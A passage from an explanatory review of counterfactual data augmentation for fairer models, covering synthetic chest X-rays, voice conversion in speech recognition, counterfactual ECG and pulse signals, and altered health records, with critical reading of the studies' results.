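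The other way was to generate an X-ray of a made-up patient. The program chose the variables by one of the three strategies, added random noise and produced an image from them. The table shows the average AUC, multiplied by 100, over 21 combinations of bias level and share of images with labels. Without synthetic images, the average was 78.90.

| Synthetic images | Hold fixed | Correlation | Causal |
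|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual copies | 79.79 | 81.54 | 81.67 |
| New patients | 80.65 | 82.15 | 82.33 |

Every version helped on average. The direction of the causal arrows made little difference, since the causal strategy beat the correlation strategy by less than 0.2 points. Knowing which variables are related helped more. The correlation strategy beat holding everything fixed by about 1.8 points for copies and 1.5 points for new patients.

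Images of new patients did better than altered copies of existing patients' images when few images had labels. The team suspects this is because each copy resembles the patient it came from, so a few labelled patients yield a narrow range of copies. However, the copies looked more realistic and tended to do better when most images had labels.

These averages overstate how much bias the method removed. With labels for only 1% of the images and no link between sex and disease, causal copies raised the AUC from 78.3 to 83.7, and new patients raised it to 87.2. There was no artificial bias to remove, so the improvement must have had another source, presumably what the generator had learned from the unlabelled images. At a bias level of 95%, the gains were smaller, from 72.8 to 74.7 and 76.2. The results with all labels available give a clearer picture of bias removal:

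| Healthy men and ill women | No synthetic images | Causal copies | Causal new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| 90% | 85.1 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| 95% | 81.8 | 84.3 | 83.1 |
| 100% | 50.3 | 52.7 | 51.8 |

When the link between sex and disease was at a level of 95%, it lowered the classifier's performance by up to 10 points, and the counterfactual copies recovered only a quarter of that loss. At 90%, they recovered none of it. Ibrahim and colleagues did not compare their method with reweighting, which needs no generator and halved the gap between the sexes in Jung and colleagues' photographs.

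### When no exception exists

In the last row, every man in the training data is healthy and every woman has an effusion. The classifier does little better than guessing, with or without synthetic images. The generator was trained on the same data, so it had no examples of men with an effusion or women without one.

When all the women in the training data have an effusion and none of the men do, a generator with separate inputs for sex and disease could use them in two ways. The sex input could control the shape of the body and the disease input the fluid, or the reverse. Both versions would reproduce every training image equally well, but they differ when given the inputs for a man with an effusion. The first produces a male chest with fluid. The second produces a female chest without fluid and labels it "ill", which strengthens the shortcut that the image was supposed to weaken.

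Resampling the real data would fail for the same reason. Monteiro and colleagues note that resampling can separate two variables only if every combination of their values occurs in the data. When 5% of the patients went against the pattern, the AUC rose from 50.3 to 81.8 without any synthetic images, far more than the generator added at any bias level. A hospital that can find some real X-rays of the missing combination should therefore collect those before trying synthetic images.

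Some generators are meant to produce combinations of patient attributes that are missing from their training data. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) withholds certain combinations of age, sex and race from training, then has radiologists assess the generated images. Generating these combinations is easier than separating two completely linked variables. If the data lacks only elderly Asian women, the generator can still learn about old age from other patients and about Asian women from younger ones. The radiologists, who were also co-authors, could judge whether an image looked realistic but presumably not whether it showed the requested race.

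### Results at a second hospital

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested their classifiers on MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital. They again trained on biased CheXpert data, with labels for 10% of the images. A gap is the difference in AUC between the best and worst groups, and all figures are multiplied by 100.

| Synthetic images | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.29 | 2.14 | 8.67 |
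| Copies, hold fixed | 89.05 | 1.96 | 6.22 |
| Copies, correlation | 89.42 | 2.02 | 7.74 |
| Copies, causal | 89.67 | 1.94 | 6.67 |
| New patients, hold fixed | 89.18 | 1.92 | 5.52 |
| New patients, correlation | 88.99 | 1.87 | 6.97 |
| New patients, causal | 89.22 | 1.99 | 5.19 |

The method was meant to break the link with sex, but the gap by sex, which was already small, fell by less than 0.3 points. The gap by age fell more, although the team had not tried to balance age. The correlation strategy reduced the age gap least, probably because it makes patients older when it adds an effusion and younger when it removes one. This fills its synthetic data with old, ill patients and young, healthy ones, which exaggerates a real correlation. The causal strategy avoids this exaggeration, but so does holding age fixed, and the two performed about equally well.

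Comparing AUC between groups can miss an important kind of unfairness. Suppose the healthy patients in one group get scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the ill ones get 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In a second group, every score is 0.2 higher. The AUC is perfect in both groups because every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one. But if the hospital treats a score above 0.45 as a sign of disease, one of the three healthy patients in the second group gets a false alarm, while none in the first group does.

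*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial difference in AUC on MIMIC in any of them. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates among racial groups was typically 12 percentage points on MIMIC and 6 on CheXpert. When the researchers combined data from the two hospitals, an AUC difference typically had to be about 0.066 to reach significance, so the test could have missed smaller ones. Measuring equalized odds would have revealed the difference in false positive rates, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not report error rates by group.

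Fairness improvements at one hospital may also disappear at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data from the same source as the training data, but the improvement did not carry over to data from elsewhere.

### Adding new patients without a causal graph

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, had already balanced medical datasets without modelling causes. They trained a diffusion model to generate images for a given diagnosis and, in some versions, a given sex or other attribute. They then generated equal numbers of images for each group, kept the proportion of each diagnosis the same, and added the results to the real training images. In Ibrahim and colleagues' terms, the generated images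 depict new patients and follow the hold-fixed strategy.

Generating an image of a new patient avoids one problem with counterfactuals, which is working out what a particular man would have looked like as a woman. An image of a new woman with fluid in her lungs only needs to resemble such women in general. The generator still has to distinguish the features related to sex from those caused by disease.

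Ktena and colleagues trained on about 201,000 CheXpert images and tested five diagnoses. On images from a different collection, the average AUC rose by 5.2% relative to the baseline, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. On CheXpert, the gap between races shrank by 31.7%, but the second collection had no race labels, so the team couldn't check whether the gap shrank there too.

These reductions look much larger than the ones on MIMIC partly because they are relative. In relative terms, Ibrahim and colleagues' causal copies reduced the sex gap by 9% and the age gap by 23%. The two studies also used different generators, diagnoses and test data, so comparing them can't show whether a causal graph is worth the extra work. Ktena and colleagues do show that a developer can reduce gaps without one.

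They also tested their method on skin photographs, with at most 100 training images from the underrepresented sex. In relative terms, classifiers trained with generated images detected dangerous conditions 27.3% better than the baseline on familiar data and 63.5% better on data from another country. Combining ordinary augmentations, such as changes in colour and orientation, improved accuracy but made the classifier less fair. *Drop the shortcuts* reports the opposite for its medical images, so the effect of ordinary augmentation seems to depend on the task.

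### Rare features that generators forget

A generator can help an underrepresented group only if it has learned what that group looks like. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (Dombrowski and Kainz, 2026) tested this by adding small artificial marks, such as a grey circle, to a few training images. The diffusion models either never produced the mark or reproduced the entire training image that contained it, whereas an ideal generator would sometimes draw the mark on a new patient.

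An unusual request made the generator return a stored image, while an ordinary one left out the rare feature, even if that feature had occurred repeatedly in training. If real features behave the same way, asking for a rare combination of race and disease could return near-copies of the few such patients in the data. These would add little variety to the classifier's training data, and those patients would lose some privacy. However, an artificial circle has no connection with the rest of the body, so it may be harder for a generator to generalise than a real sign of disease.

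### Using altered X-rays to test a classifier

Several 2026 studies use generated X-rays to find bias rather than remove it. This can help because test sets often contain too few patients from small groups. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), Mahmoud Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues generated chest CT scans for five minority groups and used them to test classifiers for COVID-19. When the groups were ranked by classifier accuracy, the order was the same on the generated scans as on a large set of real scans.

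Other studies alter the X-rays of real patients. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) makes 16 versions of each patient, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) changes the direction of the beam instead. The researchers trained effusion classifiers on data with ten different strengths of link between beam direction and effusion. The stronger the link, the more often changing the direction changed the diagnosis, while random alterations to the image had a constant effect. They also used separate generators for the training and test copies to address a problem in many of the experiments so far, where the same program makes both.

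*AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual X-rays to test classifiers for racial bias. A program encodes an X-ray, removes the information about race from the encoding, and generates Black, Asian and White versions of the image. A statistical test then checks whether a classifier's diagnoses depend on the version. The test flagged about 96% of strongly biased classifiers on both CheXpert and MIMIC, and about 15% of the least biased ones.

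Those rates are less reliable than they look because the classifiers' true bias is unknown, and the team estimated it using the same generator's representation of the X-rays. On artificial data, where the true bias was known, the test also caught 96% of biased models but flagged 22% of the nearly unbiased ones.

A race classifier assigned the requested race to 89% to 94% of the generated images, and another network could barely distinguish them from real X-rays. But neither result shows that only race had changed. Ma and colleagues assume that everything else in the image, including the anatomy and the imaging conditions, is independent of race. If hospitals take X-rays of Black and White patients under different conditions, that assumption is false, and the program may change the apparent exposure along with the race. A classifier sensitive to exposure would then seem to be biased by race.

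## Voices, heart signals and health records

A program can use formulas to change two of the main features that distinguish men's voices from women's, much as it can darken the skin around a mole in a photo. Formulas are less useful for accents, heart signals and health records, where the signs of a person's sex, age or race are harder to separate from the information needed for the model's task.

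### Shifting pitch and formants

When people speak, their vocal folds open and close many times a second. This rate is the fundamental frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), and listeners hear it as pitch. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies, called formants, which help listeners tell vowels apart. Men tend to have longer vocal folds and a longer vocal tract than women, so their pitch and formants tend to be lower.

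Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, changed both features to help a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, understand women better. Their training data consisted of 504 hours of TED talks, in which men spoke about 70% of the segments. To make a man's recording sound more like a woman's, their program takes four steps:

1. Measure the pitch throughout the recording and find its median.
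2. Draw a new median at random from a range centred on 250 Hz. For a male voice, the centre is 140 Hz.
3. Multiply the whole pitch curve by the new median divided by the old one.
4. Raise the formants by 20%, or lower them by 20% for a male voice, without changing the length of the recording.

Suppose a man's median pitch is 125 Hz and the program draws a new median of 250 Hz. A question in which his voice rose from 110 to 160 Hz now rises from 220 to 320 Hz, so the sentence keeps its melody. The words don't change, so the transcript is still correct.

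The program replaces recordings with altered ones during training instead of adding copies. In the version that worked best, it altered half of the recordings and chose the target gender at random each time, which raised the share of female voices from 30% to about 40%. If the target was the speaker's own gender, it shifted only the pitch.

A second version changed 70% of the men's recordings and 30% of the women's, always switching the gender. By the paper's own definitions, these rates would reverse the imbalance, although the paper describes the result as perfectly balanced. Of every 100 recordings, 49 of the 70 by men would become female and 9 of the 30 by women would become male, leaving 70 female and 30 male.

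The table shows word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Test set | Training | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 talks | Ordinary | 8.72 | 6.59 | 2.13 |
| 12 talks | Random target gender | 8.10 | 6.62 | 1.48 |
| 12 talks | Opposite gender | 8.40 | 7.02 | 1.38 |
| 27 talks | Ordinary | 8.51 | 10.79 | 2.28 |
| 27 talks | Random target gender | 7.67 | 10.50 | 2.83 |
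| 27 talks | Opposite gender | 7.70 | 10.59 | 2.89 |

The recogniser's errors on women's speech fell in every case. This narrowed the gap between men and women on the 12 talks but widened it on the 27 talks, where the recogniser was already more accurate for women. Fucci and colleagues suspect that accents explain the difference, because the men in the larger set had a wider range of foreign accents than the women.

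Women's error rate was lower when both pitch and formants were shifted than when only pitch was: 8.10 versus 8.33 on the 12 talks, and 7.67 versus 7.98 on the 27 talks. When the program also kept each speaker's pitch within the usual range for their gender, the overall benefit disappeared. A general method that randomly stretches all the frequencies increased errors for both sexes.

The researchers acknowledge that these rules change anatomical cues but not social ones. A man's voice raised to 250 Hz still has his intonation, hesitations and choice of words. If these differ between men and women in the training data, they remain proxies for gender, like the long hair in the edited photographs of faces.

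### Converting one voice into another

Voice conversion changes more of the cues at once. A neural network separates the words in a recording from the speaker's voice, then combines the words with another person's voice. The developer no longer has to list the cues, but has less control over what changes.

According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Sarı, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo's *Counterfactually Fair Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) converted recordings to change the speaker's apparent gender, age and education, and penalised the recogniser when its predictions for a recording and its converted copy differed. Education is hard to change this way because it probably shows more in vocabulary and grammar than in the voice, and changing the words would make the transcript wrong.

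ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, tested whether voice conversion also helps with other kinds of speech. They took a small version of Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio, and fine-tuned it on Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings from 593 people. They made counterfactual copies by converting each recording to the voice of someone of the opposite gender. Each cell in the table gives the word error rate for women, then for men.

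| Fine-tuned on | Fair-Speech | Audiobooks | Accented video calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.06 / 15.23 | 7.31 / 7.91 | 29.11 / 31.34 |
| Original recordings | 5.22 / 8.39 | 12.57 / 13.09 | 39.06 / 40.83 |
| Equal numbers of men's and women's recordings | 5.71 / 10.14 | 7.95 / 8.78 | 26.33 / 29.13 |
| Originals plus converted copies | 5.45 / 9.90 | 8.41 / 9.31 | 26.80 / 29.48 |

Men had the higher error rate here. Adding copies cut the gap between men and women on Fair-Speech from 8.2 points to 4.5, but fine-tuning on the originals alone cut it to 3.2. On the other two sets, the copies slightly widened the gap. The paper still describes the result on video calls as a gain in fairness, presumably because error rates fell for both sexes.

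Plain fine-tuning looks best on Fair-Speech and far worse elsewhere, but the comparison isn't fair because its learning rate was 100 times higher than the one used with the balanced recordings or the copies. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training, and larger adjustments could easily make a model fit familiar data better but lose accuracy on other kinds of speech. ElGhazaly and colleagues also trained two recognisers to represent the male and female versions of a sentence alike. Only the one with the higher learning rate did badly on unfamiliar speech, as plain fine-tuning had.

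With the same settings, the balanced recordings and the converted copies produced almost identical gaps on Fair-Speech, at 4.43 and 4.45 points. A developer who has enough recordings of both sexes may therefore gain nothing from converting voices.

### Accents that survive conversion

*Mitigating bias against non-native accents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the Dutch study mentioned in the first section, converted recordings of non-native Dutch speakers to the voices of English speakers to get more speech with non-native accents. The method relied on the fact that ordinary voice conversion leaves accents unchanged.

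Their first recogniser, trained on 380 hours of native speech, had a word error rate of 53.7% on text read aloud by non-native speakers and 24.9% on text read by native speakers, a gap of 28.8 points. Most of the improvement came from adding 36 hours of real recordings, including 14 hours by non-native speakers, which cut the gap to 15.8 points. Adding the voices converted by the neural network as well brought it to just under 14 points, but so did speeding up and slowing down the non-native recordings by 10% instead.

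Converting speakers' accents has had limited success. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes a 2023 preprint by Klumpp and colleagues, who gave recordings of native American English speakers seven foreign accents while keeping each speaker's voice. Speech recognition improved only for those seven accents, and a model pretrained on native speech made more errors on some accents than before.

According to the survey, people who agree to let researchers use their recordings usually haven't agreed to let a program change their apparent sex or ethnicity. The survey cites this as one reason for researchers' growing interest in fully synthetic voices.

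### When the voice carries the label

Voice conversion can change rhythm, intonation and speaking rate. These changes matter little if the label is a transcript, since a sentence spoken more slowly has the same words, but they matter much more if the label is an emotion or a disease, which can show in those features.

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CO-VADA*, used voice conversion to reduce bias in emotion recognition. Their method needs no information about the speakers' sex, age or race:

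1. Train a classifier briefly, so that it learns mainly the easiest patterns in the data.
2. For each emotion, rank the recordings by how well the classifier recognises them, and divide them into an easy half and a hard half.
3. Pair easy recordings with hard ones at random.
4. Convert each easy recording to the voice from the hard one, and keep the easy recording's emotion label.
5. Train a new classifier on the originals and the copies.

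The idea is that typical speakers are easy for a biased classifier to classify. If nearly all the angry recordings are by men, an angry woman's recording should end up in the hard half, and her voice should then replace a man's in another angry recording.

To test this, the team removed recordings from three datasets until one sex outnumbered the other by about 20 to 1 for each emotion. The table shows results for CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech. The gap combines the differences in true positive rates between men and women across emotions, using the same kind of formula as the biography experiments.

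| Training | F1 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.1 | 27.8 |
| More weight on hard recordings, no copies | 65.9 | 25.9 |
| Copies from random pairs | 65.2 | 24.0 |
| Copies from easy and hard pairs | 65.3 | 23.3 |

The full method reduced the gap by about a sixth without lowering F1. Random pairs did nearly as well as the chosen ones, so most of the reduction came from the voice conversion itself. On another of the three datasets, a competing method without voice conversion did better on both the gap and F1.

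The copies may not have removed most of the imbalance. In one split of CREMA-D, the training data had 240 angry recordings by men and 12 by women. Even if all 12 were in the hard half, which has 126 recordings, women would supply fewer than a tenth of the voices for the copies. Swapping the speaker's sex directly would have balanced the data but required labels for sex.

Researchers also use voice conversion with medical recordings. *The Voice of Equity* (2026) tests it on the task of detecting cognitive impairment. The method pairs speakers, converts each speaker's recordings to the other's voice, and makes extra copies for underrepresented groups, such as men and Spanish speakers. Long pauses and slow speech can be signs of impairment, so a converter that changes them could remove some of the evidence for the label.

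*Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) deals with dysarthria, difficulty articulating words that often results from nerve damage. Each patient in such a dataset usually has only one voice, so a model can confuse the voice with the disorder. The program swaps voices between patients' recordings and those of healthy speakers. The swap is meant to keep the original articulation, so the label should stay correct.

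### Sex and age in a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a small bump called the P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex and a broader bump called the T wave. Doctors use the shapes of these waves and the intervals between them to diagnose heart disease. Many smartwatches record the pulse as a photoplethysmogram, using light to measure changes in blood volume under the skin.

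Sex and age affect some of the features that doctors use for diagnosis. The QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, is longer on average in women than in men after correction for heart rate. An unusually long QT interval can be a sign of a dangerous rhythm problem. Arteries stiffen with age, which changes the shape of the pulse, but stiff arteries are also a sign of cardiovascular disease.

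Suppose a hospital counts a corrected QT interval as prolonged above 450 milliseconds in men and above 460 in women. A man with an interval of 455 gets the label "prolonged". If a program changes only his recorded sex, the label becomes wrong, because 455 is normal for a woman. If it also adds 10 milliseconds to the interval, the label is correct again, because 465 is prolonged for a woman. But the average difference between men and women doesn't show how long this man's interval would have been if he were a woman.

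Errors like this are hard to spot by looking at the trace. Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee (2026) warn in their review of the field, *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals*, that a generated ECG can have a convincing rhythm but wrong intervals or wave shapes. A program that cleans up heart sounds can similarly remove a murmur along with the noise.

According to the review, researchers still want generated signals because real examples of some conditions are scarce. One widely used collection has 21,799 ECGs, but only 73 show atrial flutter and 27 show supraventricular tachycardia, two abnormally fast heart rhythms. Most generators therefore aim to add examples of rare diseases or repair damaged recordings.

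A limited search found no study that swapped sex, age or race in heart or pulse signals to reduce bias. The nearest work, *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), alters heartbeats to switch a classifier's output between normal and abnormal, which helps explain the classifier's decisions. All 5,000 heartbeats came from one patient with severe heart failure, so the data could not have shown how sex or race affects an ECG.

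### Turning a normal pulse into atrial fibrillation

*PulseFlow* (Pham, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example of a counterfactual pulse. The program takes a pulse recording with a normal rhythm and generates one with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), keeping age, sex and body mass index the same.

The program first compresses a 30-second recording x, which consists of 3,750 measurements, into a list of 128 numbers, z. A second network, f, converts z into noise terms u, taking into account the rhythm and the patient's details, which we can call c. This network is invertible, so it can also run backwards. To make the copy, the program keeps u and changes only the rhythm, which turns c into c′:

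z′ = f⁻¹(f(z; c); c′)

It then decodes z′ into a waveform and adds back the details lost when it compressed the original. These are the abduction, action and prediction steps from the section on faces.

As with faces, data from separate groups doesn't determine the correct counterfactual, because a program that reversed the patients' ranking could fit the data as well as one that preserved it.

Pham and colleagues narrowed the choice with recordings from 400 patients who had been in both normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation at different times. During training, the program converts a patient's normal recording to atrial fibrillation and compares the result with that patient's actual atrial fibrillation recording. It also does the reverse. The recordings aren't perfect matches, because the patient's condition may have changed between them, but they give evidence about individuals that the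 two groups alone can't provide.

In one version of the program, removing these pairs raised the average error in the timing of a patient's heartbeats from 113 to 142 milliseconds. A classifier recognised atrial fibrillation in 93.1% of the full program's copies and 92.6% of real cases. Another test, which matched each copy to one of 20 patients, identified the right patient 17.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% for real recordings of the same patient in the other rhythm and 5% for guessing.

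The team then used the copies to train a classifier for a different group of patients, who were having surgery. The table shows its AUC, multiplied by 100.

| Real patients with atrial fibrillation in training | No copies | Best competing generator | PulseFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 83.8 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 81.4 | 87.5 | 87.9 |

The copies helped most when real examples were scarcest. Each test included only eight patients with atrial fibrillation, and the results varied by several points depending on which patients were in the training data.

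A developer could use this method to reduce bias, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with generated X-rays. If a dataset had few women with atrial fibrillation, the program could turn women's normal recordings into ones that show the condition. Pham and colleagues didn't test this or report results by sex or age.

Their program also takes sex as an input, so someone could change that instead of the rhythm. But there is no equivalent of the 400 patients for sex, because the same heart can be recorded in two rhythms but not in both a man and a woman. Many different changes to a recording would be possible, with no evidence about individuals to determine which one the program should make.

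### Counterfactual patients

A health record can list a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and test results, as well as their sex. Changing only the sex, as one might swap a pronoun in a sentence, can produce a record of a patient who could not exist, because the other entries may not fit the new sex.

Suppose a woman's record includes diabetes during pregnancy, a prescription for contraceptive pills and a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre. If a program changes "female" to "male", the first two entries no longer make sense. The haemoglobin level is still possible but now suggests anaemia, which doctors commonly diagnose below 12 in women and below 13 in men. A valid copy might need a higher haemoglobin level or a new diagnosis of anaemia. Deleting every entry related to pregnancy may also remove information that helps explain her later health.

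Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, used a generator to change the whole record. They tried to predict which of 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospitals would stay at least seven days (20% did) and which would die in hospital (2.3% did), using what was known by midnight on the day of admission. The sensitive attributes were race or ethnicity, gender and age.

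Each record had 368,117 yes-or-no entries, such as whether a doctor had ever ordered a particular test or drug. The records didn't include test results, so the generator didn't have to handle values such as haemoglobin levels.

The generator was a variational autoencoder, which works much like the encoder-decoder used on faces. The encoder estimates a patient's background factors u from the record and the sensitive attribute. The decoder then produces a record and an outcome from u and a new value of the attribute, so the copy has its own label. For example, if a patient went home after three days but the decoder predicts an eight-day stay had they belonged to another group, the label changes from "short" to "long".

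This led Pfohl and colleagues to propose a combination of counterfactual fairness and equalized odds. A model should make the same prediction for a patient and their counterfactual if both have the same outcome, but not necessarily if the outcomes differ. With one counterfactual per patient, training minimises

loss on (x, y) + λ₁ · loss on (x′, y′) + λ₂ · (g(x) − g(x′))²

where x′ and y′ are the generated record and outcome, and g is the logit. The last term applies only if y = y′. It is a version of Garg and colleagues' logit pairing. The table shows the results for race and ethnicity, where disagreement is the average of the squared differences in the last term.

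| Training | Long stay: AUC | Long stay: disagreement | Death: AUC | Death: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.851 | not reported | 0.893 | not reported |
| λ₂ = 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.0011 | 0.820 | 0.0046 |
| λ₂ = 10 | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

The penalty almost eliminated the disagreement. Accuracy fell slightly for predicting long stays but much more for predicting deaths, where the AUC dropped from 0.893 to 0.800. Some of that drop occurred even without the penalty, perhaps because the model was also learning from generated patients.

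Without the penalty, changing a Black patient's race to any other lowered the predicted chance of a long stay on average, and changing another patient's race to Black raised it. The penalty greatly reduced these differences. But accuracy didn't become more equal between groups. The AUC for predicting long stays fell from 0.838 to 0.823 for Black patients and from 0.847 to 0.837 for white patients.

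### Fair only according to the generator

The same generator made the counterfactuals for training and testing, so the low disagreement shows only that the model makes similar predictions for the generator's versions of a patient. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the generator could differ arbitrarily from reality and still fit the data. A model that is fair by this measure could therefore be unfair to real patients.

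The causal graph is a likely source of error. It includes only two causes, the sensitive attribute and the background factors, and training pushes the background factors to have the same distribution in every group. Any difference between the records of Black and white patients therefore counts as an effect of race, even if it arises because they live in different places or because the hospital admits them for different reasons.

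One of the groups, patients whose race was "unknown", is defined by missing data rather than a personal characteristic. Of these 3,593 patients, 7.2% died, about three times the overall rate. Some may have arrived too ill for staff to ask their race. The generator treated "unknown" like any other race, so it could produce a version of a white patient with race "unknown", though it is hard to say what that version's health should be.

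Allowing the outcome to change can also preserve bias. If one group stays in hospital longer because of worse care, the generator can learn this pattern and assign a longer stay to a patient moved into that group. Because the outcomes then differ, the penalty doesn't apply and the model can keep making different predictions. Keeping the original label would prevent this, but would be wrong when the attribute affects the disease.

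### What a valid clinical copy would need

These cases suggest four requirements for changing a patient's sex, age or race in a clinical signal or record:

1. Known physiological effects. The developer needs to know which features the attribute changes, by how much, and how the effect varies between people. Measurements must also separate the body from the equipment. Bao and colleagues note that a pulse recording depends on the device, where it sits and how hard it presses on the skin, so if men and women wore different devices, a generator could mistake the device for an effect of sex.
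2. Repeated or matched recordings. Recordings of the same people decades apart could show how ageing changes an individual's pulse. For sex and race, the closest substitute is usually a comparison of different people with the same age, diagnosis and equipment. This can improve an estimate of the average effect, but it can't reveal one person's counterfactual.
3. Expert checks. A cardiologist can reject an ECG with impossible intervals and decide whether the original diagnosis still applies. A doctor can do the same for a man whose record mentions a pregnancy. But experts can't confirm changes they can't see, such as the signs of race in a chest X-ray.
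4. A stated causal graph. Suppose doctors order a certain heart test less often for women than for men with the same symptoms. If the graph has an arrow from sex to the test order, turning a woman into a man may add the test to her record. Without that arrow, her record stays as it was, and the missing test remains a proxy for her sex. Other researchers can challenge the choice only if the developer publishes the graph.
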